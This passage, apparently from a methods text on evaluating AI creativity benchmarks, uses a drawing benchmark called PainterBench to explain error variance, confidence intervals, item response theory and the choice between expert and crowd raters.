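More ratings per drawing reduce only the last term. More replicates reduce the last two, and more items reduce all three.

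Luna's scores have a variance of 0.47² = 0.22. About 0.10 of this is rating error, which would be 1.2 with a single rating. Nobody has published how the other 0.12 divides, so we assume for illustration that half is model-by-item variance, half is replicate variance and none is item variance.

| Shapes | Drawings per shape | Ratings per drawing | Total ratings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
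| 30 | 5 | 12 | 1,800 | 0.055 |
| 30 | 5 | 24 | 3,600 | 0.052 |
| 30 | 10 | 12 | 3,600 | 0.050 |
| 60 | 5 | 12 | 3,600 | 0.039 |
| 150 | 1 | 12 | 1,800 | 0.038 |

Doubling the ratings per drawing barely helps. Using 150 shapes once each would beat all the other designs on the original budget, but it would lack the replicates that a G-study needs.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) makes this kind of projection for AILuminate, a safety benchmark that AI judges score. Going from one judge and one prompt wording to three of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the original cost. Using five wordings, three judges and eight repetitions would raise the cost to 120 times the original and cut the error by only another 5%.

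The formula leaves out the habits that a fixed group of raters brings to every item, which adding items cannot average out. If some raters like one model's style more than the others do, the formula needs another term, $\sigma^2_{mj}/n_j$, which does not depend on the number of items. If $\sigma^2_{mj}$ were 0.05 and two experts rated every drawing, this term alone would give a standard error of 0.16, about three times the 0.055 in the table.

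Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this effect in about 350,000 scores that AI judges gave to answers from language models. On questions from MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, a single current judge could not reach a reliability of 0.80, however many questions were used. At first, 99.8% of Anand's repeated requests to the judges returned a stored copy of the earlier reply, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

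Primi and colleagues point out that generalizability theory estimates how much variance raters cause but, unlike the many-facet Rasch model, does not correct individual scores for a rater's strictness.

### A confidence interval for one model

The usual way to calculate a confidence interval is to treat all the drawings as independent. For Luna, the standard error is then 0.47/√150 = 0.038, and the 95% interval is

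$$3.12 \pm 1.96 \times 0.038, \quad\text{or 3.04 to 3.20}.$$

But Luna's 150 drawings come from only 30 shapes. If a certain curve always led Luna to draw the same excellent fish, we would learn hardly more from five drawings based on that curve than from one. If this happened with every shape, we would have 30 pieces of information instead of 150, and the true standard error would be √5 ≈ 2.2 times as large as the calculated one.

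Luna's real position is somewhere in between. With the invented split above, the standard error is 0.055 and the interval is 3.01 to 3.23. If all of the 0.12 were model-by-item variance, the standard error would be 0.068 and the interval 2.99 to 3.25. The first interval would be right only if there were no such variance. The published intervals for GPT-6 Astra (0.80 to 0.83) and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite (0.33 to 0.37) are about as wide as those from the independent calculation, so they are too narrow if shapes suit some models better than others.

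This makes little difference to PainterBench's main conclusions. GPT-5.6 Sol, at 3.45, is well above Luna by any of these calculations, and Grok 4.5, at 3.12, is indistinguishable from Luna.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the similarity of scores within a group. On one reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering by passage tripled the standard error of a model's score, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, cites this tripling as if it came from repeated answers to the same question. With five drawings per shape, clustering by shape can increase the standard error by a factor of at most 2.2.

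When a model answers each item more than once, Miller suggests averaging the scores for each item and then calculating the standard error from those averages. For PainterBench, that means 30 averages per model.

The choice of shapes counts as a source of error if the claim is about shapes in general. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, notes that someone who cares only about one specific set of questions can ignore the error from choosing them. For Luna's performance on exactly these 30 shapes, the standard error would be about 0.033. But a computer program generated the shapes, and they are interesting only as examples of shapes in general.

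Comparing two models on the same shapes removes the item variance, because an easy shape raises both models' scores. Wang measures the benefit on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two typical models, the smallest statistically significant difference is about 11 percentage points if we ignore the pairing, and 2 to 4 points if we compare the models problem by problem and average repeated answers. Pairing would help much less on PainterBench, because its shapes apparently do not vary in difficulty nearly as much as programming problems do.

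### The average, the best and the share above a threshold

Suppose three models each make five drawings, with these composite scores:

| Model | Scores | Mean | Best | Share scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.2, 3.3, 3.4, 3.5, 3.6 | **3.40** | 3.6 | 0% |
| B | 1.5, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0, 4.8 | 2.76 | **4.8** | 20% |
| C | 1.4, 1.6, 4.0, 4.0, 4.2 | 3.04 | 4.2 | **60%** |

Each model is best by a different measure. A suits somebody who will use the first drawing they get. B is better for an illustrator who asks for five and keeps one, and C for a company that needs a steady supply of drawings scoring at least 4. That last result depends on the threshold. If 3 were good enough, A would win, because all of its drawings score at least 3.

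Haase and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average originality and Grok 4.1 came third, but 66 of the top 1% of responses were Grok's and only 35 were Gemini's. Luck is probably not the main reason for this reversal. Grok ranked first when the prompt told it that it was the most creative person on the planet and as low as eleventh with other prompts, so its best work depended heavily on the prompt. The researchers recommend at least 50 attempts per prompt to estimate how often a model produces something exceptional, whereas PainterBench has five per shape.

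The same distinction affects comparisons with people. In *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, Koivisto and Grassini (2023) asked 256 people and three chatbots to think of unusual uses for everyday objects. The chatbots did better on average, partly because people had more poor ideas, but the best human ideas matched or exceeded the chatbots'. *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI* describes a replication that changed the instructions, the time people had and the number of AI responses, because the original conditions had put people at a disadvantage.

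The best humans compare less favorably with AI on PainterBench, where GPT-6 Astra's *average* score is higher than the scores of all but one of the 300 human drawings. However, the human sample wasn't selected for talent.

Best-of-several scores have two biases. The first is that more attempts give more chances of a high score. Saretzki, Fratzl and colleagues (2026), in *Are children really more creative than adults?*, asked 92 preschoolers and 70 adults for uses for a tin can and scored each person on the average of their three highest-rated ideas, so that people with many ideas would not have an advantage. This only partly works. Suppose one person gives ten ideas and another gives three, and their ideas are equally good on average and equally varied. The first person's top three will still average about one standard deviation higher than the second person's three. A benchmark avoids this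 bias if every model makes the same number of attempts.

The second bias comes from rating error, because the drawing with the highest score often happened to get generous raters. If we pick five of Luna's drawings at random, the best score among them averages about 3.67. But only about half of the variance in Luna's scores reflects real differences between the drawings, so if new workers rated the winning drawings, the average score would drop to about 3.4. Using half of the ratings to choose the best drawing and the other half to score it would remove this bias.

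### Repetition and variety

Because raters judge drawings one at a time, none of these three measures would change if a model made the same excellent drawing 150 times.

The models in PainterBench often repeated themselves. Luna put the word "cosmic" in 92 of its 150 titles (61.3%), Mistral Large 3 drew a robot in half of its trials, and Claude Sonnet 5 drew a face in 39%. The models had no memory of their earlier drawings, so they could not detect the repetition. Luna also used "cosmic" in 79 of 150 titles in a side experiment where it wrote its drawings as SVG code instead of placing marks one call at a time.

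A title is weaker evidence than a drawing, since a cosmic fish and a cosmic clock are different pictures. It is also hard to compare each model with people, because the human titles came from many different people, and one person asked for 150 drawings might well repeat themselves too. The most common words in the human titles, "face" and "house", each appeared in only about 6% of them. A fairer comparison is with the titles from all the models together, 10% of which contained "cosmic". The word appeared in titles from 12 of the 14 models.

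The simplest measure of variety is the chance that two random drawings by the same model share a subject. Robots alone bring this chance to about 25% for Mistral Large 3, while snails contribute about 6% for GPT-6 Astra.

*Entropy* takes all the subjects into account. If $p_c$ is the share of drawings with subject $c$, then

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c.$$

The entropy $H$ is zero if every drawing has the same subject and highest if all the subjects are equally common. Suppose a model draws robots half of the time and divides the other half equally among five other subjects. Then $H$ is 1.50, and $e^{1.50} = 4.5$, so the model has about as much variety as one that uses 4.5 subjects equally often. Six equally common subjects would give 1.79. The result depends on the categories, because a researcher who groups robots with other machines in the drawings will find less variety.

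Haase and colleagues calculated entropy over ten themes, such as gardening and survival. They also counted exact repeats: 99.5% of GPT 5.1's ideas were unique, whereas Gemma 3 27B repeated specific phrases in 64% of its outputs. Exact matching is easy but misses rewording, so all 92 of Luna's cosmic titles could count as unique. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) instead uses *semantic entropy*, which is calculated after grouping responses by meaning. For drawings, a researcher could use an image-recognition model to turn each picture into a list of numbers, then measure the average distance between the lists for pictures drawn by the same model.

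Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender did measure distances of this kind, but from each model's drawings to the nearest human ones. Every model's average was at least 1.9 standard deviations above the typical distance between human drawings. This measures novelty rather than variety, so a model that always drew the same strange robot would score well. Novelty and variety can even move in opposite directions. *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger models do better in studies that compare models' writing with text from the web, but are less varied in studies that compare a model's responses with one another.

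Variety is not a substitute for quality either. Random scribbles would have plenty of it, so a benchmark needs to report both.

### Correlations that vanish within models

PainterBench's logs record the number of marks, or *drawing operations*, in each picture. Across all 2,100 drawings, this number correlates with rated creativity at 0.53. If we calculate the correlation separately for each model's 150 drawings, the average is only 0.06, so the higher figure doesn't show that models should draw more.

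Six invented drawings show how this can happen:

| | Operations | Creativity |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 10, 20, 30 | 2.0, 2.3, 2.0 |
| Model Y | 60, 70, 80 | 3.4, 3.7, 3.4 |

The correlation between the number of operations and drawing quality is exactly zero within each model. It rises to 0.93 when the two models are pooled, because Y uses more operations than X and also makes better drawings. The pooled figure mostly reflects the difference between the two models, which could have many causes.

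The real data look similar. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and Llama 4 Maverick, two of the lowest-rated models, averaged about 10 operations per drawing, compared with 47 for GPT-6 Astra and 71 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. More capable models probably produce drawings with better ideas and more detail. The pattern has exceptions even between models. Claude Opus 5, for example, averaged 161 operations but came eighth.

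Rating error weakens the correlations within models, but not enough to explain the gap. If half of the variance within a model is error, the 0.06 would rise to only about 0.08 with perfect ratings. The number of operations *per round* behaves much the same, with a correlation of 0.59 pooled and 0.16 within models. (The main text of the paper pairs the 0.59 with the 0.06, which belong to different measures in its own appendix.)

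Even a strong correlation within models would not prove that extra marks make a drawing more creative, because a good idea might take more marks to draw. An experiment in which Luna switched to SVG code provides better evidence. Luna used fewer operations per drawing, 58 instead of 71, and its creativity score rose from 0.61 to 0.68. The counts are not strictly comparable, because one SVG operation can draw a long, complicated curve, but the result does not support the idea that more marks mean more creativity.

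## What item difficulty means and how it is estimated

Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender found that PainterBench's 30 starting shapes account for almost none of the variance in creativity ratings. That could mean that the shapes are equally hard to draw from, or that the ratings don't show which ones are harder.

### Hard to draw, hard to judge, expected to be hard

*Item difficulty* is how hard it is to earn a high rating on an item, for models of a given ability and raters of a given severity. A starting shape is difficult if models that usually draw well get lower ratings with it. *Judging difficulty* is how hard it is to tell how good a response is, so it is a property of each drawing rather than of the starting shape. *Predicted difficulty* is how hard people expect an item to be before any model has tried it.

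An item can be difficult for models even if their responses are easy to judge. For example, if every model submitted an empty canvas when asked to draw a particular shape, raters could easily assign scores, and those scores would be very low.

Suppose two shapes both have a mean rating of 3. Shape X got a 3 from everyone, and shape Y got a 1 from half of the raters and a 5 from the other half. They have the same item difficulty if we go by the mean. But with two drawings per shape and four raters, Y's ratings could have come about in two ways:

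| | Ratings of drawing 1 | Ratings of drawing 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shape X | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Shape Y, if raters disagree | 1, 1, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 5, 5 |
| Shape Y, if drawings differ | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |

If raters disagree about the same drawing, Y's drawings may be hard to judge, or people may just have different tastes. If the raters agree perfectly on each drawing but the drawings differ in quality, the shape leads to either very good or very bad drawings. We can only tell these cases apart by looking at each drawing's ratings separately. Shape X's drawings aren't necessarily easy to judge either, because raters who don't know what to think often choose the middle of the scale.

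Averages hide similar differences in benchmarks that have answer keys. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement by the US standards agency NIST, describes NIST AI 800-3, a statistical analysis of 22 language models' answers. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables and one about formal logic. The table questions varied more in difficulty, while the models answered the logic questions less consistently when asked them again.

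The analysis also compared the question writers' difficulty labels with models' actual results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Questions labelled as hard for undergraduates, hard for graduates and suitable for experts all had about the same median difficulty. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for models than for people, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. Someone who picks out "hard" starting shapes by eye could easily misjudge their difficulty in the same ways.

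### From mean ratings to the Rasch model

The simplest estimate of an item's difficulty is how far its mean rating falls below the mean for all items:

$$d_i = \bar{y} - \bar{y}_i.$$

If the drawings from one shape average 2.6 and all the drawings average 3.0, the shape's difficulty is 0.4 points.

This works only if every item gets the same mix of models and similar raters. Suppose a strong model averages 4 on any shape and a weak one averages 2. If the strong model makes three of the four drawings from shape 1 but only one of the four from shape 2, the shapes will average 3.5 and 2.5, and shape 2 will look a point harder even though each model does equally well on both. Differences between raters can have the same effect. In the five-drawing table, B's ratings averaged 1.8 points lower than C's, so a shape that only B rated would look much harder than one that only C rated.

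*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) examines this problem in a simulation where some AI systems skip tests in a non-random pattern. Simple averages became misleading when the tests also differed widely in difficulty, but a model that estimated ability and difficulty together recovered the true values. However, the simulated data came from the same kind of model, so the result doesn't show that the method would work as well on real data.

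In PainterBench, every model drew from every shape five times, so no shape looks hard because of which models tried it.

The many-facet Rasch model accounts for differences among models and raters by estimating item difficulty ($\delta_i$) alongside model quality and rater severity. Language testers use it for essay exams. For example, Eskin's *Writing Task Performance and First Language Background on an ESL Placement Exam* estimates the difficulty of the writing tasks separately from the severity of the raters.

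Suppose the difficulty of a shape rises by one unit. The log odds of each rating rather than the one below it fall by 1, so the odds are multiplied by $e^{-1} = 0.37$. For a model of quality 1 and an average rater, with the same thresholds as before, the odds of a 4 rather than a 3 fall from 1.65 to 0.61. The effect on the whole scale depends on how good the model is:

| Model quality | Average rating, difficulty 0 | Average rating, difficulty 1 | Chance of at least 4, difficulty 0 | Chance of at least 4, difficulty 1 |
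|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.48 | 3.87 | 92% | 68% |
| 1 | 3.87 | 3.00 | 68% | 30% |
| 0 | 3.00 | 2.13 | 30% | 6% |

The same unit of difficulty lowers the best model's rating by 0.61 points and the other two models' ratings by 0.87, because the best model is close to the top of the scale. If we estimated difficulty from mean ratings, the shape would therefore seem easier in a study of excellent models than in a study of average ones. The Rasch estimate of its difficulty would be 1 in both studies.

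Rasch difficulties are only relative, because adding the same number to every model's ability and every item's difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) explains this property for a related family of models. Researchers usually fix the scale by setting an average to zero, so the ratings can show that one shape is harder than another, but not that PainterBench as a whole is hard.

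### Item response theory and the number of models

The Rasch model belongs to *item response theory* (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams with right and wrong answers. In AI research, the models take the place of the students. A common version gives the probability that model $m$ succeeds on item $i$ as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_m-b_i)}}.$$

The difficulty $b_i$ is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of success on item $i$. The discrimination $a_i$ is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. Setting every discrimination to 1 gives the basic Rasch model. Other versions add a floor to the chance of success, because models can guess correctly, and a ceiling, because strong models still make mistakes.

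To use this for drawings, we could count any composite score of at least 4 as a success. That would treat a 3.9 the same as a 1, so the graded response model would be better, with starting shapes in place of the judges.

The ceiling can reveal items that aren't really hard. Land and Bikel analysed the answers of 114 models to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. They looked for questions that stronger models were *less* likely to get right, since a wrong answer key would cause that pattern. They flagged 874 questions, of which 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the other questions. (GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, made these judgements by comparing the opinions of several strong models.)

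A similar pattern could occur in PainterBench, even though it has no answer key that could be wrong. Suppose stronger models turn a certain curve into clever visual jokes that most raters miss, while weaker models turn it into ordinary fish. The stronger models might then get lower ratings. The basic Rasch model would just treat the shape as hard, but it would be more accurate to say that the shape measures something different from the other shapes.

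IRT needs many models to estimate an item's difficulty well. With the basic Rasch model, one right or wrong answer provides the most information about difficulty when the chance of success is 50%. With $M$ models, even if we knew all their abilities exactly, the standard error of the difficulty would be at least

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.25M}}.$$

For 14 models, the minimum standard error is 0.53, so a 95% interval would extend more than one unit in each direction. A shape with an estimated difficulty of 0 could have a true difficulty of 1, a difference that cuts a model's chance of a 4 or better from 68% to 30% in the table above. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes an analysis with 192 models, for which the minimum would be 0.14. Items on which every model succeeds or every model fails provide almost no information. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 questions because all the models except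 the specialized reward models gave the same answer.

PainterBench has each model draw each shape five times, which would reduce the minimum standard error to 0.24 if the attempts were independent. Its five-point ratings also contain more information than success or failure alone. But if a shape suits some models and not others, repeated attempts by the same model will tend to get similar ratings, and only testing more models will make the difficulty estimate more precise.

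Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how well these methods work under conditions typical of AI research. Human exams usually have many more test takers than questions, while benchmarks often have few models and thousands of questions. The models' abilities may also be skewed or clustered, and the standard software was designed for data from human testing. The researchers simulated results based on six language model benchmarks, under three versions of IRT and 18,000 sets of conditions, then tried to recover the true values with four estimation methods. The traditional methods sometimes could not handle the largest benchmarks. The faster methods could, but they sometimes gave unreliable item estimates and model rankings when there were few models or their abilities did not follow a bell curve.

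PainterBench is small enough for the traditional methods, but it has only 14 models, and they are not a random sample. Nine come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three from each. Four models scored between 0.35 and 0.42 on creativity, and the next one scored 0.52. With such data, I'd trust the simple mean for each shape more than a model that also estimates each shape's discrimination.

### How hard a response is to judge

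The methods above treat models as the test takers. To measure judging difficulty, we can treat the raters as the test takers and the responses as the questions. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, did this with a model called GLAD, for tasks in which people sort images into two categories. The probability that rater $j$ labels image $n$ correctly is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j\beta_n}},$$

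where $a_j$ is the rater's skill and $\beta_n$ is how clear the image is. The judging difficulty is $1/\beta_n$. If an image has a clarity of 1, a rater with a skill of 2 will be right 88% of the time and a rater with a skill of 0.5 will be right 62% of the time. At a clarity of 0.1, those figures drop to 55% and 51%. In the Rasch model, a difficult item lowers the chance of success towards zero, but in GLAD a difficult image turns everyone's answer into a coin toss.

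GLAD does not need to know the correct labels. It estimates them together with skill and clarity, in a loop:

1. Start with rough values for each rater's skill and each image's clarity.
2. Use those values to calculate how likely each possible label is for each image.
3. Adjust the skills and clarities to fit those probabilities better.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the values settle.

Suppose a rater with a skill of 2 says that a smile is genuine, and two raters with a skill of 0.5 say that it is not. If the image has a clarity of 1 and both labels were equally likely beforehand, the log odds that the smile is genuine are 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, which is a probability of 73%, so the skilled rater outweighs the other two. If the clarity is only 0.1, the probability is 52%, and we don't know whether the smile is genuine.

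Whitehill and colleagues tested GLAD on 160 photographs of smiles, labelled by 20 online workers. GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a majority vote. In a simulation with equal numbers of easy and hard images, GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for a method that estimated only the raters' skill and 11.2% for a majority vote. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) tested standard IRT models on six datasets. On most of them, the estimates of skill and difficulty made without the correct labels correlated highly with those made with them.

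GLAD assumes that each item has a correct label. It would suit judging whether a grid of zeros and ones shows a K, but not whether a drawing of a snail is creative. If a rater usually disagrees with everyone else, GLAD can give that rater a negative skill and reverse their answers. This is useful if the rater has misunderstood the instructions, but if the rater just has unusual taste, GLAD would count their dislike of a drawing as evidence that it is good.

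*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure of difficulty that needs no correct answer. It uses a many-facet Rasch model, which predicts each rating from the quality of the response, the severity of the rater and the criterion being judged. The *residual hardness* of a response on one criterion is the average distance between the actual ratings and the predicted ones. If the model predicts a 3 from every rater, ratings of 3, 3, 3 and 3 have a residual hardness of 0, and ratings of 1, 1, 5 and 5 have a residual hardness of 2.

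The researchers used 1,600 summaries of news articles, which eight people had rated for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. They had 17 fairly small language models rate the same summaries. Quality estimates from the people and the models correlated at 0.37, but residual hardness correlated at only 0.15. With only the three expert raters and the seven largest models, the rank correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but was still only 0.09 for residual hardness. The models had particular trouble with consistency: 75% of the summaries counted as hard for them on this criterion, compared with 51% for people. For coherence, 35% counted as hard for the models and 57% for people.

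Noise may explain part of this gap, since an average distance based on three or eight people's ratings is imprecise, and that imprecision weakens correlations. Residual hardness can also be high when raters agree. The Rasch model gives each summary a single quality value for all four criteria, so if a summary reads well but gets the facts wrong, the model might predict a 3 for consistency when everyone gives it a 1. The residual hardness would be 2, although nobody found the summary hard to judge. Cong and colleagues therefore treat the measure as a diagnostic tool, not as a property of the response.

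A researcher can also check whether there are enough ratings to estimate judging difficulty. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) describes how to do this for AI models that grade students' answers. The researcher simulates grading results from the estimates of the models' grading abilities and the answers' difficulties, then estimates both again from the simulated results. If the new estimates differ greatly from the originals, the originals are not precise enough to interpret.

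### How ratings can hide a hard item

Even with plenty of models and raters, a hard item can look easier than it is if raters make allowances for it. Suppose a shape is one unit harder than average, but everyone who rates a drawing based on it recognizes this and is one unit more lenient. The Rasch model contains only the sum of severity and difficulty, so the two changes cancel out and the shape's estimated difficulty is zero, the average.

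This can happen even if raters feel no sympathy. Raters who see 30 drawings based on the same shape may compare them with one another and give the best ones a 5, however good the drawings from other shapes are. Amabile's method encourages this comparison. It works well for ranking drawings made from one shape, but it removes the differences between shapes from the ratings.

Elite gymnastics offers some evidence that judges can make too much allowance for difficulty. Gymnasts get one score for the difficulty of a routine and another for how well they perform it. *The Harder the Task, the Higher the Score* (Morgan and Rotthoff, 2014) found that gymnasts who attempted harder routines also got higher scores for their performance. The judges may not have been biased, because better gymnasts probably choose harder routines. *Revisiting difficulty bias, and other forms of bias, in elite level gymnastics*,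 a follow-up with newer data, found a large effect for women but none for men.

Raters can make allowances only for difficulties they know about. In one of PainterBench's side experiments, GPT-5.6 Luna could draw only with dots, and the workers rating its drawings did not know about the restriction. The model's creativity score fell from 0.59 to 0.51, with a 95% interval for the drop of 0.03 to 0.14. The workers had no reason to be lenient, so the ratings reflected the extra difficulty.

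If an item is ambiguous, people may in effect be doing different tasks. When asked for unusual uses for a brick, one person may picture a solid red brick and another a hollow grey one. Witczak, Krzysik and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling stimulus ambiguity reduces spurious creative ideation variance*, tested whether adding a picture would reduce the resulting differences. Among 22 people who saw some objects as words alone and others as words with pictures, the variance of the creativity ratings was 0.59 without pictures and 0.50 with them.

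The evidence is weak, however. In the same experiment, the researchers compared 24 other people who saw only words with 21 who always saw pictures with the words, and found no difference in variance. The pictures also lowered the average creativity rating in the first comparison, from 1.41 to 1.32 on a scale from 0 to 4, so they may have narrowed people's ideas as well as clearing up a misunderstanding. PainterBench's line fragments are ambiguous too, and a model that interprets a curve as a snail's shell has a different drawing problem from one that interprets it as a wave, but the benchmark is supposed to measure that choice, among other things.

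### PainterBench's starting shapes

Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender estimated the effect of the shapes with a *mixed model*, a type of regression that can estimate how much a group of items varies. They used it to predict each drawing's creativity score from the AI model that drew it and the type of shape, either a line fragment or the outline of an object. The regression also included an adjustment for each of the 30 shapes, which raised or lowered the predicted scores of all drawings made from that shape. The variance of these adjustments was close to zero.

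Too little data probably doesn't explain this. Each shape has 70 drawings, so the error in its mean rating is between 0.05 and 0.09 on the five-point scale, depending on how much the shapes suit some models better than others. If the shapes' true means typically differed by 0.2 or more, the analysis would very probably have detected it.

The simplest explanation is that the shapes really are about equally hard. They are all simple black lines, and a model can add whatever it likes around them. Another side experiment supports this. Luna's creativity score was 0.59 on a blank canvas and 0.61 with a starting shape (95% interval for the difference, −0.06 to 0.03). If having a shape at all makes so little difference, the choice of shape probably doesn't matter much either. But this experiment had only 30 blank-canvas drawings, all by one model.

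The workers could also have hidden real differences by making allowances for the starting shapes, although this seems less likely. They knew that each drawing had started from an incomplete shape, but the shape was black like the rest of the drawing, so it would often have been hard to tell which lines the model had been given. The makeup of the batches is a bigger concern, and the paper does not describe it. If each batch had contained drawings from only one shape, standardizing the ratings would have hidden any differences between the shapes.

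The near-zero variance also leaves room for three kinds of difference between shapes:

- Line fragments could be easier or harder than outlines as a group. The mixed model counts that difference under the type of shape, and the paper does not report its size.
- A shape could be easy for some models and hard for others. If GPT-6 Astra does half a point better than usual with a certain curve and Grok 4.5 does half a point worse, the curve's average stays the same.
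- Shapes could differ in how easily they lead to a recognizable drawing, because the analysis covers only creativity. An outline of a pair of scissors already looks like something before the model has drawn a single line.

The researchers have released all the individual ratings, so others can investigate each of these possibilities.

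## Expert judges and crowds

All of PainterBench's ratings came from online workers. A panel of illustrators might have ranked the models differently. There is no answer key to show which ranking is right, so what counts as a good drawing depends partly on who judges it.

*Beyond New and Appropriate* (Kaufman and Baer, 2012) reviews studies of who should judge creative work. It defines an *expert* as someone with recognized standing in a field, such as an artist whose work has been shown in galleries. Reaching that level usually takes about ten years. A *novice*, such as a student who rates poems for course credit, has no relevant qualification. A *quasi-expert*, such as a student on a graduate art course, has more experience than a novice but no recognized standing. *Trained non-experts* have practised on examples that experts have already rated. Crowd raters are mostly novices, though a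 few may be illustrators.

### The argument for experts

The argument for using experts has three premises:

- Experts notice more in a piece of work than other people do.
- Experts agree with one another more.
- What the qualified people in a field agree on is what quality in that field means.

If all three are true, the average expert rating is the best score available, and a crowd's average is at best a cheap approximation.

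Some evidence suggests that experts notice more. Kaufman and Baer describe a study in which professional flower designers and undergraduates rated the same designs. The variance between designs was twice as high in the professionals' ratings, so they distinguished more sharply between good and bad designs. But experts may not have this advantage on every criterion. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, mention a study of student art in which the ratings of experts and interested non-experts were correlated for originality but not for craftsmanship or quality. PainterBench's workers were told to rate the idea and ignore the technique, and experts may have the least to add when judging ideas.

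There is better evidence that experts agree with each other more than novices do. Kaufman and colleagues asked 205 college students to write a very short science fiction poem in about ten minutes. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated the poems for creativity. The reliability of the average rating (Cronbach's alpha) was 0.83 for the poets and 0.94 for the students, but there were about ten times as many students, and ten students would have reached only 0.58. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.33 for a single poet and 0.12 for a single student.

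But experts don't always agree. In a study of children's musical compositions, the three composers disagreed so much that the researcher could not use their ratings, while music teachers agreed with one another and with music theorists.

A researcher can make up for non-experts' lower agreement by using more of them, so higher agreement isn't a strong reason to prefer experts. About 37 students would have been as reliable as the ten poets. But the two groups' averages correlated at only 0.22, and correcting for the unreliability of both averages raises this to just 0.24, so adding students would not have brought their average much closer to the poets'. The students had a fairly consistent standard, but it differed from the poets'.

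(The poets also seemed much harsher, with an average of 3.1 against the students' 4.5. That gap is hard to trust, because the highest average the paper reports for the students is 6.88, on a scale that stops at 6.)

### Whose agreement defines quality

When the two groups disagree like this, the choice between them depends on the third premise. Kaufman and Baer think the experts' opinion should win whenever experts and novices disagree. They point out that panels of experts award the Nobel and Pulitzer prizes, and that only other experts can overrule them. They also ask what it would mean if non-experts all agreed that *Twilight* was the best film of the millennium.

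This is closer to a definition than a finding. If experts are right by definition, no study of novices could count against them. The definition also doesn't specify which experts to ask. When Teresa Amabile had three groups with some relevant knowledge rate collages by 22 girls, the artists' ratings correlated with the art teachers' at only 0.65 and with the psychologists' at 0.44.

Experts may also agree because they were taught the same things. In consensual assessment, researchers must not train the judges, but judges who graduated from similar art schools have already had years of training.

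Kaufman and Baer see a paradox in asking experts to judge work that might change the rules their own standing depends on. They think this matters mainly for revolutionary work, and that experts are still the best judges of the everyday creativity that most studies measure.

### The argument for crowds

The simplest argument for crowds is that most creative work is made for ordinary people. Kaufman and colleagues accept that a film studio trying to predict ticket sales may learn more from novices than from critics. If a company wants to know whether its customers will enjoy a model's drawings, the opinions of five art professors are only indirect evidence.

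A large crowd also averages out individual errors and odd tastes. In a second study by the same group, of short stories, the average ratings of experts and of 106 novices correlated at 0.71. Kaufman and Baer consider that too low for important decisions about individuals but possibly good enough for comparing groups. Comparing models on a benchmark is like comparing groups. Still, the researchers could only learn that the crowd did well on stories and badly on poems by having experts rate both.

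Agreement between experts and novices may depend as much on the kind of novice as on the kind of work. In one of Amabile's studies, poets and five well-educated people who were not poets rated cinquains, a five-line form often taught in primary schools, and the two groups' ratings correlated at 0.80. Those poems were about as simple as the science fiction poems, for which the correlation was 0.22. Similarly, college students' ratings of 680 films correlated with critics' ratings at 0.43, while ratings from websites where film fans vote correlated at 0.72.

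Kaufman and Baer accept novices as judges in three situations: when the aim is to learn what novices think, when earlier research shows that novices match experts on that kind of work, and when training has made them agree with experts. PainterBench clearly fits the first situation if we read its scores as the opinion of online workers. We would need evidence for the second to read them as the opinion of the art world.

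It is also unclear who the experts would be. Kaufman and Baer suggest that some tasks, such as writing captions for photographs, have no obvious experts. Turning a bent line into a picture with a few black strokes may be another such task, since a cartoonist, an art teacher and a psychologist who studies drawing tests could all reasonably claim to be experts.

### Trained writers and general readers

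The most detailed recent comparison, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), concerns prose. The researchers recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American graduate programs in creative writing. These writers and three AI models that are now old wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. The researchers paired each of the 150 human passages with an AI passage on the same content.

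Three of the writers and 19 general readers judged each pair without knowing where the passages came from, and the writers never judged their own work. The general readers came from a pool of 516 college-educated people recruited online. The judges chose which passage was better written and which came closer to the style of the original author, whose own passage the readers could see.

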